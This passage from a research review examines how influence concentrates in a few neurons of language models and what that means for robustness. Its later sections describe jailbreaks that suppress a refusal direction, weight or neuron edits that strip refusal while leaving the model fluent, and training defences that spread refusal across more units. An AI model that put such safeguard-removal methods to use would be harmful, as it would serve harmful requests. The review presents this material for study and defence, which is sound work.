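Experiments can also miss neurons because of the measure they use. Zhang and Nanda studied a head that lowers the probability of the correct name. On the corrupted prompts, that probability was only 0.03, so restoring the head could reduce it by at most 0.03, barely enough to count as a detection. They missed the head when they measured probability but found it when they measured the difference between the two names' scores, so they recommend score differences over probabilities. Gong and colleagues measured super-neurons only with a sum of probabilities, so they could have overlooked neurons that suppress an already unlikely concept.

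### Searching among many neurons

Anyone who searches enough neurons will find some with large effects. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a post about the exploratory Gemma-2-2B experiments discussed earlier, ranks 239,616 hidden units by the difference between their activations on two prompts, multiplied by the gradient of the model's preference for one answer. Changing the top 100 units moved the scores by 11.06 in the intended direction, compared with 0.05 for random units. A commenter objected that sorting by gradient should find a small group with a large effect even if the neurons were random.

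A simple calculation supports the objection. Suppose each unit's effect on one prompt is a random draw from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top 100 of 239,616 units would average about 3.6, for a total of about 360. A random group of 100 would usually total between −20 and 20, and the average total over many such groups would be close to zero. The ratio of the selected units' effect to the random units' effect could therefore be enormous even if no unit had a special role.

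The 100 units do change the output on that prompt, and chance does not make the effect unreal. But they may have no consistent function that would show up on other prompts. Testing this takes two precautions:

- Researchers select neurons on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another. A neuron that scored high only because of peculiarities in the first set should lose most of its advantage on the second.
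- They compare the selected neurons with random ones from the same layers and the same type of vector, with similar activations. Otherwise, the selected neurons may do more damage only because they are larger.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues took the first precaution and part of the second. They selected coordinates using 500 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then tested the models on another 500. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the seven models.

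| Coordinates masked | Selected | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 |

The random controls matter most in the last row, where masking the selected coordinates caused a 15-point drop and masking the same number of random ones did nearly as much harm. The replacement value also matters. When the researchers replaced each coordinate with its mean instead of zero at the 1 per cent level, masking selected coordinates lowered accuracy by 7.88 points and masking random ones lowered it by 5.82, so the gap shrank from about 6 points to 2.

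The same researchers also checked whether their method mainly picks coordinates with large or variable activations. They randomly labelled half of a set of grammatical sentences "ungrammatical", then ran the method separately on two halves of the mislabelled data. The two searches had about 1 per cent of their selected coordinates in common, compared with 63 to 95 per cent for the real labels. If the method mainly picked coordinates with large or variable activations, it should have found the same ones in both halves despite the false labels.

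Finding the same neurons repeatedly does not show that they are important. Across the 67 grammatical patterns, masking the coordinates that the researchers found most consistently did not cause significantly more damage. In DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Base, masking the selected coordinates lowered accuracy by only 0.76 points, compared with 20.91 in Gemma-3-4B. Qin and colleagues and Ji and colleagues both found mostly the same neurons when they used different texts. This shows that their searches are stable, but the evidence that the neurons matter comes from masking them.

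### Would another autoencoder find the same super-neurons?

Two SAEs can learn different features from the same activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on identical data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched features across each pair and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other SAE.

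In a feed-forward block of Pythia-160M, SAEs shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 features. In Llama 3 8B, they shared only 30 per cent of 131,000. Even among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Many of the unmatched features had a clear meaning, so they were not simply noise.

The number of features connected to a neuron could be more stable than the features themselves. Suppose a neuron connects to 500 of 32,768 features, or about 1.5 per cent, and a new SAE replaces 58 per cent of the features. If the replacements connect to the neuron at the same rate, about 290 of them will be connected to it, give or take 17. A neuron near the threshold of 500 could gain or lose super-neuron status, but one with 900 connections would almost certainly keep it. This assumes that a neuron's tendency to connect to many features comes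 from the model and not from the SAE, which nobody has tested for super-neurons.

Shared features can also change the count. Two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.7 differ by a vector of length 0.77. If that difference is spread evenly over the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 Small, each coordinate differs by about 0.03, which is enough to lower an entry from 0.21 to 0.18, below the threshold for a connection.

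The type of SAE matters as well. According to Paulo and Belrose, earlier studies of GPT-2 found that SAEs shared over 90 per cent of their features, but those studies used smaller SAEs with a different activation function. In their own experiments, larger SAEs overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Gong and colleagues could check their counts by training several SAEs of each type and reporting the range for each neuron.

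Features can also look meaningful in a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found that their features scored about as high on automated measures of interpretability as those from trained models. This can happen because even a random network preserves some of the structure of its input. For example, a feature can respond consistently to legal language because legal texts use distinctive words.

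A readable description is weak evidence that the model uses a feature. This matters for super-neurons because their feature counts depend on such descriptions. Repeating the count in an untrained copy of GPT-2 Small would provide a baseline. If some coordinates there also had more than 500 connections, the number alone would be weak evidence of what the trained model had learned.

### One word with two meanings

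A neuron that is active for both river banks and financial banks may be responding to the word "bank" rather than combining two concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, argue that measures of polysemanticity often confuse these two cases. They compared the hidden units active in pairs of sentences, using 407 words with several meanings and nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. The sentences in each pair used either the same word or different words, with either the same or different meanings.

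They summarise the comparison in one ratio. With P for the similarity of the activations when only the word is the same, S when only the meaning is the same, B when both are the same and N when neither is, it is

R = (P − S) / (B − N)

A positive R means that a shared word produces more similar activations than a shared meaning does. In Llama 2 70B, P was 0.117 and S was 0.076, so R was 0.45. P was higher than S in all nine models.

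Much of this may come directly from the input. Ait Hou and Hwa computed the same ratio for the token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, and planned to take a higher ratio in the hidden units as evidence that the effect was not simply inherited. The embeddings had ratios of 0.71 to 0.88, while the ratio in GPT-2's hidden units fell from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth. They still conclude that the effect is not simply inherited, but these numbers fit a simpler account in which the model starts with the word's form and gradually separates its meanings.

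One experiment tested what the neurons do by replacing the activations of 142 hidden units in GPT-2 with their averages and measuring perplexity on sentences with each of the two meanings. It did this for units that distinguish the meanings, "sense-blind" units that do not, and random units.

| Units replaced | Change in perplexity, meaning A | Change in perplexity, meaning B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for meaning A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
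| Selective for meaning B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The units for meaning B had a clear and specific effect. The result for meaning A is weaker because random units changed perplexity on the same sentences slightly more, although in the opposite direction. Sense-blind units had little effect on either meaning, which supports the claim that they do not help tell the meanings apart.

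SAEs do not remove the problem. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, between 18 and 36 per cent of the features active on these words did not distinguish their meanings. One GPT-2 feature responded similarly to both meanings of 232 different words and was active on 47.5 per cent of all inputs, although its description on Neuronpedia mentions only intensifying adjectives and adverbs. Its SAE has about as many features as the SAEs that Gong and colleagues took from Neuronpedia, and may be one of them.

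Shared words probably inflate the feature counts of super-neurons only moderately. If a neuron responds to "bank" and the SAE has separate features for the two meanings, the neuron gains two connections from one word. But it would need 250 such words to reach 500 connections this way. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard measure of polysemanticity for shared words, they reclassified only 6.5 to 10.4 per cent of the GPT-2 neurons it had flagged as polysemantic. They call this a conservative estimate because they corrected only for the 50 units that respond most reliably to each word.

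### How the four main studies compare

| Study | Masking and amplification | Replacement values | Selection of neurons | Use of SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues, super-neurons | Both | Multiples of the activation from 0 to 20 | By feature count; no control neurons with equally large activations | The whole definition depends on them |
| Qin and colleagues, critical neurons | Both, but amplification in only two models | Multiples from −5 to 5 | On one text, with tests on others; random neurons usually did far less harm | None |
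| Ji and colleagues, keystone neurons | Both, but amplification in only two models | Zero, averages, the value at the first generated token and activations of random neurons | On four prompts, with tests on benchmarks; random neurons usually did far less harm | None |
| Liu and colleagues, perturbation probing | Both | Multiples from 0 to 5 | On a small set of prompts, with tests on others; no reported test of amplification on true premises | None |

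Qin and colleagues have the clearest evidence of a large effect, but they tested only multiples of the original activation. Their results do not show whether the model needs the information in critical neurons or only a large value. Ji and colleagues tried more replacements, and holding keystone neurons at their average activation still caused a collapse. This makes it less likely that the choice of zero as a replacement caused the collapse. However, they averaged over whole responses, and a single average can be wrong at individual tokens.

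The case for super-neurons has the most gaps, because it lacks matched controls and depends on one set of SAEs. The perturbation-probing study predicts the effect of individual hidden units and tests the prediction on new prompts. So far, the results show control over the choice between "No" and "Yes", but not an understanding of when a premise is false.

### Is a neuron the right unit of explanation?

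Hidden units have a practical advantage over SAE features because they are a fixed part of the model. Two researchers who look up the same index in the same layer will always find the same unit, but their SAEs may give them different features. Explaining a model through its hidden units also avoids the error that an SAE introduces when it reconstructs activations.

Hidden units may also be more informative than is often assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that explanations based on hidden units can be as sparse as those based on SAE features. On a standard test of subject–verb agreement, about 100 hidden units were enough to control the model's behaviour. This result does not apply to super-neurons or critical neurons, which are output or residual-stream coordinates, because there is less reason to expect those to be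 individually meaningful.

Polysemanticity is the main argument against using neurons to explain a model. In the Gemma-2-2B experiments, hidden units were typically active on 10 to 25 per cent of tokens, and most had no recognisable pattern. The author found the highest-ranked units easier to interpret because their activations had sharper peaks. But large differences in activation raise a unit's rank, so units with sharp peaks would tend to rank highly whether or not they had a clear function. A hundred units can also control a behaviour without any of them having a meaning a person could name.

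Explanations based on single neurons also fail when several groups of neurons can do the same job. In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied such groups in GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. They call them degenerate knowledge neurons, after the biological term for different structures that can perform the same function. Each group can supply a given fact on its own, but it also helps to store other facts. For example, two groups might both store the same fact about COVID-19, while one also helps to store the capital of China and the other the capital of the United States.

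To find these groups, Chen and colleagues identified neurons linked to a fact and clustered them by the strength of their connections. They kept the clusters that could produce the correct answer without the others. When they suppressed the groups for a fact one after another, the probability of the answer fell by less than 20 per cent as long as one group remained, and by about 40 to 60 per cent once all were suppressed.

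Part of this pattern follows from the method, which keeps only groups that can produce the answer on their own. The score that Chen and colleagues use to compare methods also exaggerates some differences, because it divides the jump at the final step by the standard deviation of the earlier drops. If the earlier drops are 9 and 11 per cent and the last is 50, the score is 40. If the earlier drops are 5 and 15 per cent, the score is only 8, although their average is the same.

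The degenerate knowledge neurons also seem to matter when a model learns. After Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B on altered versions of the facts, the neurons whose weights had changed most overlapped with the degenerate knowledge neurons by about 80 per cent in both models. The overlap with random neurons was about 3 per cent in GPT-2 and less than 1 per cent in Llama 2 7B.

If these results hold, it is misleading to say that a particular neuron stores a particular fact, because the model can produce the fact without that neuron and the neuron also helps to store other facts. Masking the neuron alone might suggest that it does nothing, while masking it together with all its substitutes might suggest that it stores only the fact being tested. A complete explanation would have to identify each group of neurons and the facts it supports.

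### Neurons that change only the model's confidence

Some neurons adjust a model's confidence rather than represent a topic. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, describe "entropy neurons", hidden units with unusually large output weights that make a model more or less certain without favouring any particular token. They write mostly in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero, so they add almost nothing directly to any token's score. But they increase the residual stream's norm, and the final normalisation then shrinks all the scores.

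Suppose the residual stream has a length of 10, and the only two tokens have scores of 6 and 4. The first token then has a probability of 88 per cent. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 7.5 at right angles to everything that affects the scores. The total length rises to 12.5, so normalisation reduces the scores by 20 per cent, to 4.8 and 3.2. The first token is still the most likely, but its probability falls to 83 per cent.

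Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in models with up to 7 billion parameters. They also describe "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Such a neuron can shift a prediction towards or away from common words, whatever the text is about.

Several methods in this field would overlook an entropy neuron. Liu and colleagues' measure of a unit's contribution would be close to zero, because it counts only direct effects on the scores. A test that counts only correct answers would often show no change either, because the order of the tokens stays the same. Perplexity would reflect the change in confidence but not its cause. Masking the neuron while holding the final normalisation at its original scale, the control suggested earlier for super-neurons, could reveal that cause.

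## What does the concentration of influence mean for robustness?

Concentrated influence makes a model easy to break for anyone who can edit its weights or activations. Accidental damage is less concerning because it rarely hits the few units that matter most, although compression needs some care. No one has shown that ordinary text can trigger the effects researchers see when they amplify super-neurons.

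A model can have one of these weaknesses without the others, so each needs its own evidence. Most experiments so far have tested only deliberate changes inside the model.

### Changes inside the model

Masking four neurons or deleting one weight can destroy a model's ability to write. Both require access to the weights or to the activations while the model runs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has that access to their own copy, but normally only the operator has it for a model behind an online service.

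Someone who can edit a model's weights could also ruin it by overwriting all of them, but when influence is concentrated, a much smaller edit can be enough. Changing one of seven billion weights leaves the file's size the same and its statistics almost the same. A checksum, a short code computed from the whole file, would still expose the change unless the attacker could replace the checksum too.

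An edit that removes one behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, but leaves the model fluent is harder to notice than one that makes it print rows of backslashes, and is probably more dangerous.

### Can ordinary text have the same effect?

Gong and colleagues amplified super-neurons by factors of up to 20. As of October 2026, no known published study has measured whether a normal prompt ever drives a super-neuron's activation that high. A simple way to check would be to record each super-neuron's activation over several million tokens of ordinary text and compare the largest value with those in the experiment. If a neuron's activation is usually near 2 and never exceeds 10, setting it to 40 shows how the model responds to an edit rather than to ordinary text.

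Gong and colleagues tried to steer larger models through prompts, but their work does not fill this gap. In the revised study, the chosen tokens worked only slightly better than random ones, and they did not check whether super-neurons were involved.

There is better evidence that specially written prompts can suppress something a model depends on. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, studied a direction in activation space that is more active when a model refuses a harmful request. Six kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) reduced activity along this direction by up to 83 per cent.

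In one version of Gemma2-9B, an attack reduced this activity by 96.4 per cent and succeeded on 82 per cent of harmful requests. Restoring the activity while the model wrote its answer cut the success rate to zero, whereas adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80 per cent. The loss of activity therefore helped cause the model to comply.

These prompts were very unusual, and the direction combines many neurons. The prompts also pushed activity along the direction towards zero, which resembles masking more than amplification. The result shows that input can disable an influential part of a model, but not whether it can make a super-neuron twenty times as active.

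### Rounding and extreme values

Quantisation compresses a model by rounding its weights, and sometimes its activations, to a small set of evenly spaced values. A common 8-bit scheme allows 127 steps on either side of zero, and the largest value in a group determines the size of the step:

step = largest magnitude / 127

Suppose we quantize a group of activations to 8 bits, and the group contains one value of 800 and many of about 0.5. The step between representable values is 6.3, so every 0.5 rounds to zero. If we store the 800 separately and the next largest value is 2, the step is 0.016 and 0.5 rounds to 0.504. Reducing the 800 to 2 would also make the step small, but it would destroy a massive activation that the model may need.

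Yu and colleagues, who discovered super weights, replaced the extreme activation with a typical value before rounding and restored it afterwards. Llama-7B had a perplexity of 5.68 on WikiText-2 before compression and 5.83 after plain 8-bit rounding of weights and activations. Preserving the extreme activation lowered perplexity to 5.74, compared with 5.71 for SmoothQuant, a more elaborate method. Preserving one value therefore removed about 60 per cent of the increase in perplexity, although the increase was small. When rounding weights, they kept the super weight exact and clipped the other large weights, which allowed larger groups of weights to share a step size.

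Another approach is to rotate the axes of the residual stream before rounding, which spreads out the extreme value without changing what the model computes. An activation of 800 spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates becomes 12.5 in each, because the length of the vector stays the same. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses such rotations, and the perplexity of its 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B on WikiText-2 was at most 0.47 higher than the original model's.

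Park and colleagues (2025) instead prevented extreme values from forming during training. After 4-bit rounding, their 1.4-billion-parameter model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. The change added a training overhead of about 2 per cent. Extreme values therefore do make models sensitive to rounding, but engineers have several ways to reduce this sensitivity.

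### Random damage and memory faults

Random damage must be extensive to do as much harm as the loss of a few important neurons. Ji and colleagues masked growing numbers of random neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 90 keystone neurons among about 1.25 million. The second column below shows the expected number of keystone neurons in a random selection of each size.

| Random neurons masked | Expected keystone neurons | MMLU (%) | MATH500 (%) | C4 perplexity |
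|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 71.3 | 49.6 | 11.8 |
| 1,408 | 0.1 | 70.5 | 47.8 | 12.0 |
| 8,576 | 0.6 | 57.9 | 22.0 | 14.9 |
| 14,272 | 1.0 | 49.7 | 13.0 | 19.0 |
| 43,136 | 3.1 | 21.4 | 0 | 142 |

The model got worse gradually, and its mathematics declined before its general knowledge did. Other models were more fragile. Masking 126 random neurons in Qwen3-8B lowered its MATH500 score from 94.2 to 63.8 per cent, while its MMLU score stayed at about 82 per cent. A long calculation gives small errors more chances to spoil the answer, so a test of short answers can miss this kind of damage.

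Memory faults change stored weights instead of silencing neurons. In a seven-billion-parameter model with only one super weight, a fault in a random weight has a one-in-seven-billion chance of hitting it. It matters more which part of the stored number the fault changes.

Computers store a weight as a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a fraction that sets its digits. An error in the last digit of a 16-bit number usually changes it by less than 1 per cent. But in one common format, an error in the exponent can multiply a weight of 0.02 by 65,536, giving 1,311. If the input to that weight is 0.5, its contribution rises from 0.01 to about 655, which is as large as many massive activations.

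An accidental change to a single bit can turn an ordinary weight into a destructive one. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) examined 19 image classifiers and estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of a model's weights could each lower accuracy by more than 10 per cent if the wrong bit changed. Super weights are far too rare to explain this result. The study did not cover language models, but they store numbers in the same way.

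Error-correcting memory repairs most isolated errors. Software can also reject weights outside the expected range, which would catch a change from 0.02 to 1,311. A similar limit on activations would need exceptions for massive activations, because clipping them could cause the collapse that the limit is meant to prevent.

### Fine-tuning a few neurons or a few weights

If a few units matter so much, adjusting only those might be an efficient way to teach a model something new. Two studies tested this idea and got opposite results.

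Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on 10,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. They updated all weights in one run and only the weights of keystone neurons in the other, using the same data and training settings. They repeated the comparison with 10,000 examples for WildGuard, which tests whether a model can recognise unsafe content.

| Model | Test | Before (%) | All weights (%) | Keystone only (%) |
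|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500 | 49.6 | 31.4 | 51.2 |
| | GSM8K | 83.4 | 70.1 | 84.3 |
| | MMLU | 70.9 | 62.5 | 69.8 |
| | WildGuard | 71.5 | 75.7 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | MATH500 | 23.6 | 25.0 | 29.8 |
| | GSM8K | 29.3 | 45.0 | 50.3 |
| | MMLU | 41.1 | 41.4 | 44.8 |
| | WildGuard | 52.0 | 69.2 | 73.4 |

Keystone-only training did better than full training on every test here, but full training was a weak baseline for the 8B model because it made the model much worse at mathematics. A lower learning rate might have avoided that. Keystone-only training raised the 8B model's original MATH500 score by 1.6 points, or eight problems out of 500. The 1B model gained far more, although some of its gain may come from learning the answer format that the scoring program requires.

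The weights also changed by a puzzlingly small amount. Ji and colleagues report an average change of 5 × 10⁻⁸ for keystone weights in the 8B model. At their learning rate, one full-sized optimiser step would move a weight by about 2 × 10⁻⁵, 400 times as much. Probably either the average includes many frozen weights or rounding discarded most of the updates.

Subramanian and colleagues trained only what they call super weights in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. They used 2,251 questions from ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. They compared this with LoRA, which trains two narrow matrices and adds their product to a larger matrix, so that a few trained numbers change every entry in the larger matrix. The table shows the results for OLMo-1B.

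| What they trained | Trained numbers | ARC-Easy accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.7 |
| Top super weights | 100 | 25.3 |
| Top super weights | 4,096 | 26.3 |
| Top super weights and their neighbours | 36,864 | 25.6 |
| Random down-projection weights | 4,096 | 64.2 |
| LoRA on attention | 2.1 million | 66.9 |
| LoRA on down-projections | 1.31 million | 68.8 |

OLMo-7B showed the same pattern. Its score fell from 73.3 to about 26 per cent when the super weights were trained and rose to 77.3 per cent with LoRA on attention. The random control makes it unlikely that training so few weights is itself the problem, but that control was run only once, on the smaller model. Ten runs of LoRA on attention averaged only 62.9 per cent, so the table is not enough to tell whether LoRA is better than training random weights.

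Most of the trained weights were probably not super weights as Yu and colleagues defined them. Yu and colleagues list only two for OLMo-1B, so at least 98 of the 100 weights in the smallest set were other weights. Subramanian and colleagues also describe the selection inconsistently. They write in the methods section that they chose the largest weights, but in the limitations section that they used Yu and colleagues' coordinates. The experiment is better evidence against training a set of unusually large weights than against training true super weights.

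Subramanian and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which a large weight produces a large activation, then a large gradient, then a large update, though they acknowledge that they have not proved this. Adam, the optimiser they used, complicates the explanation because it makes steps similar in size whether gradients are large or small. But the effect of a step still depends on the input. Changing a weight by 0.01 shifts its output by 5 if the input is 500, and by only 0.005 if the input is 0.5.

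Even that cannot be the whole explanation, because direct training changed the weights by 8 per cent on average and 31 per cent at most, while Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by up to 3 with little effect. The collapse more likely came from changing many other large weights together, in different directions.

The two studies can both be right because they trained different things:

- A keystone neuron has a whole row or column of weights. The 90 neurons in the 8B model have about 370,000 weights and the 42 in the 1B model have about 86,000, so both sets are larger than any set of isolated weights in the other study. Training a whole row can change which combinations of inputs a neuron responds to, while training one weight can change only the strength of one connection.
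- Ji and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the rate in the super-weight study. Smaller steps are less likely to upset a sensitive part of the model.

Neither result shows that important units are the best ones to train. Ji and colleagues did not train an equal number of random neurons, and in the other study random weights worked well. A fair test would train keystone neurons, random neurons, super weights and random weights in the same model, with a separately tuned learning rate for each.

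### Spreading refusal over more units

Two studies, one by Coalson and Hong and the other, *NeuronGuard*, by Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), report that a model's refusal of harmful requests can depend on a few neurons. Both try to fix this by training the model to refuse while the parts it currently uses for refusal are disabled.

Coalson and Hong work with directions. In each of ten rounds, they identify a direction that contributes to refusal and block it along with all the earlier ones. They then train the model to minimise

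loss = refusal loss with the directions blocked + λ · difference from the original model on harmless prompts

The refusal loss is low when the model refuses harmful requests despite the blocked directions. The other term, weighted by λ, discourages the model from refusing everything. Raising λ from 0 to 2 increased Gemma2-2B's compliance with harmless prompts from 40.8 to 94.5 per cent, while the success rate of attacks rose only from 0.1 to 1.8 per cent. The main experiments used a λ of 1.

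The defence cut the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak from 28 to 1.6 per cent across five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The best competing defence reached 2.1 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the competing defence refused more harmless requests.

The retrained Llama3-8B had several directions that could each trigger refusal. Activating any one of three directions made it refuse over 90 per cent of harmless requests. With all ten directions blocked, it complied with only 1 per cent of harmful requests. Another version, trained with only the newest direction blocked in each round, complied with 97 per cent of harmful requests. It had also learned several directions, but they did not work independently.

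The redundancy is incomplete. When the researchers searched the trained Llama3-8B for a new direction and blocked it, the model complied with 17 per cent of harmful requests. It also complied with over 83 per cent when an attacker could write the first words of its reply. The ten directions from training are not equally effective backups, because the last five were almost inactive on all prompts.

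Coalson and Hong also tested the models against attacks on individual safety-related neurons. Three of the four original models complied with at least 85 per cent of harmful requests while losing less than 8 per cent of their general accuracy. The retrained models lost about 19 per cent of theirs before they first passed 85 per cent compliance. Spreading refusal over more directions also made it harder to remove refusal without reducing the model's general accuracy.

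Gao and colleagues work with neurons directly and add the defence while fine-tuning the model for another task. Every 200 steps, they identify the 5 per cent of neurons in each layer most closely linked to recognising harmful requests. They train the model to refuse both with and without those neurons, and to give similar outputs in both cases. As other neurons take over this role, they identify those in the next search and train the model to refuse without them too.

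The safety training and the other task can pull the weights in opposite directions. When this happens, Gao and colleagues pick one of the two gradients at random and remove the part that opposes the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) · g₂

For example, if g₁ is (3, 1) and g₂ is (−1, 1), the corrected g₁′ is (2, 2). This is perpendicular to g₂, so to a first approximation a small step along it no longer worsens the other objective.

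The researchers tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on film-review sentiment, the models gave unsafe responses to between 81 and 89 per cent of harmful requests when their neurons were attacked. The defence reduced this to between 2 and 4 per cent. It also reduced the success rate of five prompt-based attacks from between 15 and 41 per cent to at most 1 per cent. When the researchers fixed the set of neurons in advance instead of updating it during training, the neuron attack succeeded 29 per cent of the time in the Llama model, compared with 4 per cent when the set was updated.

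Gao and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a layer has s safety neurons, each of which an attacker can exploit with probability α, and the defence covers a share ρ of them. Under their assumptions, the attacker's chance of exploiting at least one falls

from 1 − (1 − α)^s to 1 − (1 − α)^((1 − ρ)s)

With 20 neurons, an α of 0.1 and a ρ of 0.8, it falls from 88 to 34 per cent. The guarantee assumes that attackers cannot use the neurons that were silenced in training, but those neurons are active again in the finished model. It also assumes that neurons fail independently. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the defence than the guarantee is.

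### What the extra redundancy costs

The main drawback of Coalson and Hong's method is that models refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. Compliance with such requests fell from 92 to 80 per cent on average, and from 72 to 46 per cent in Llama2-7B. Compliance with ordinary instructions and accuracy on general tests each fell by only about 1 point. The test prompts came from the same two collections as the harmless training prompts, so the drop in compliance could be larger on unfamiliar requests.

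NeuronGuard lowered accuracy on the fine-tuning task by 1 to 7 percentage points, with an average of about 3. The largest drop was in school mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Gao and colleagues measured task accuracy and attack success but not how often the model refused harmless requests, so their results may understate how much NeuronGuard reduces the model's usefulness.

Both methods also use more computation during training. Coalson and Hong's method uses about twice as much per update as ordinary fine-tuning, and they repeat the process for ten rounds, though most of the benefit in Gemma2-2B came within the first seven. Neither method slows the finished model down, because both disable parts of it only during training.

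### Protecting the model's language ability

These two defences protect refusal, but neither study tested whether the same kind of training would stop a model from losing its language ability altogether when someone masks its critical neurons.

Designs without massive activations, such as Sun, Chen and colleagues' modified GPT-2 and Park and colleagues' model, are the most promising tested alternative, but neither group checked whether masking a few neurons could still make the model collapse. Removing massive activations might also have a drawback, since Fahradyan and colleagues suggest that these activations simplify a network's response to small changes in its input.

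Other remedies are still proposals, with no experimental results yet. Qin and colleagues suggest adding redundancy around critical neurons and monitoring them while a model is in use. Ji and colleagues suggest compression methods that specially protect keystone neurons.

Backing up the most important weights would take little storage. The four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct are output coordinates, each calculated from 8,192 weights. A spare copy of all 32,768 weights would add about 0.003 per cent to the size of the model. The copy would help to repair memory faults, but it would not stop an attacker who could change both copies.

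Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct still works when its critical activations are half their usual size, so a monitor could raise an alarm when they fall below that level, before the model collapses. This alarm would miss attacks that leave critical neurons alone and change only a narrower behaviour such as refusal.

Redundancy inside the model would make an attack harder but not impossible. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct already has some redundancy. It keeps working as long as any one of its four critical neurons remains, so an attacker has to mask all four. Training might raise that number to 40 or 400, and the useful measure of success would be how much more of the model an attacker had to change.
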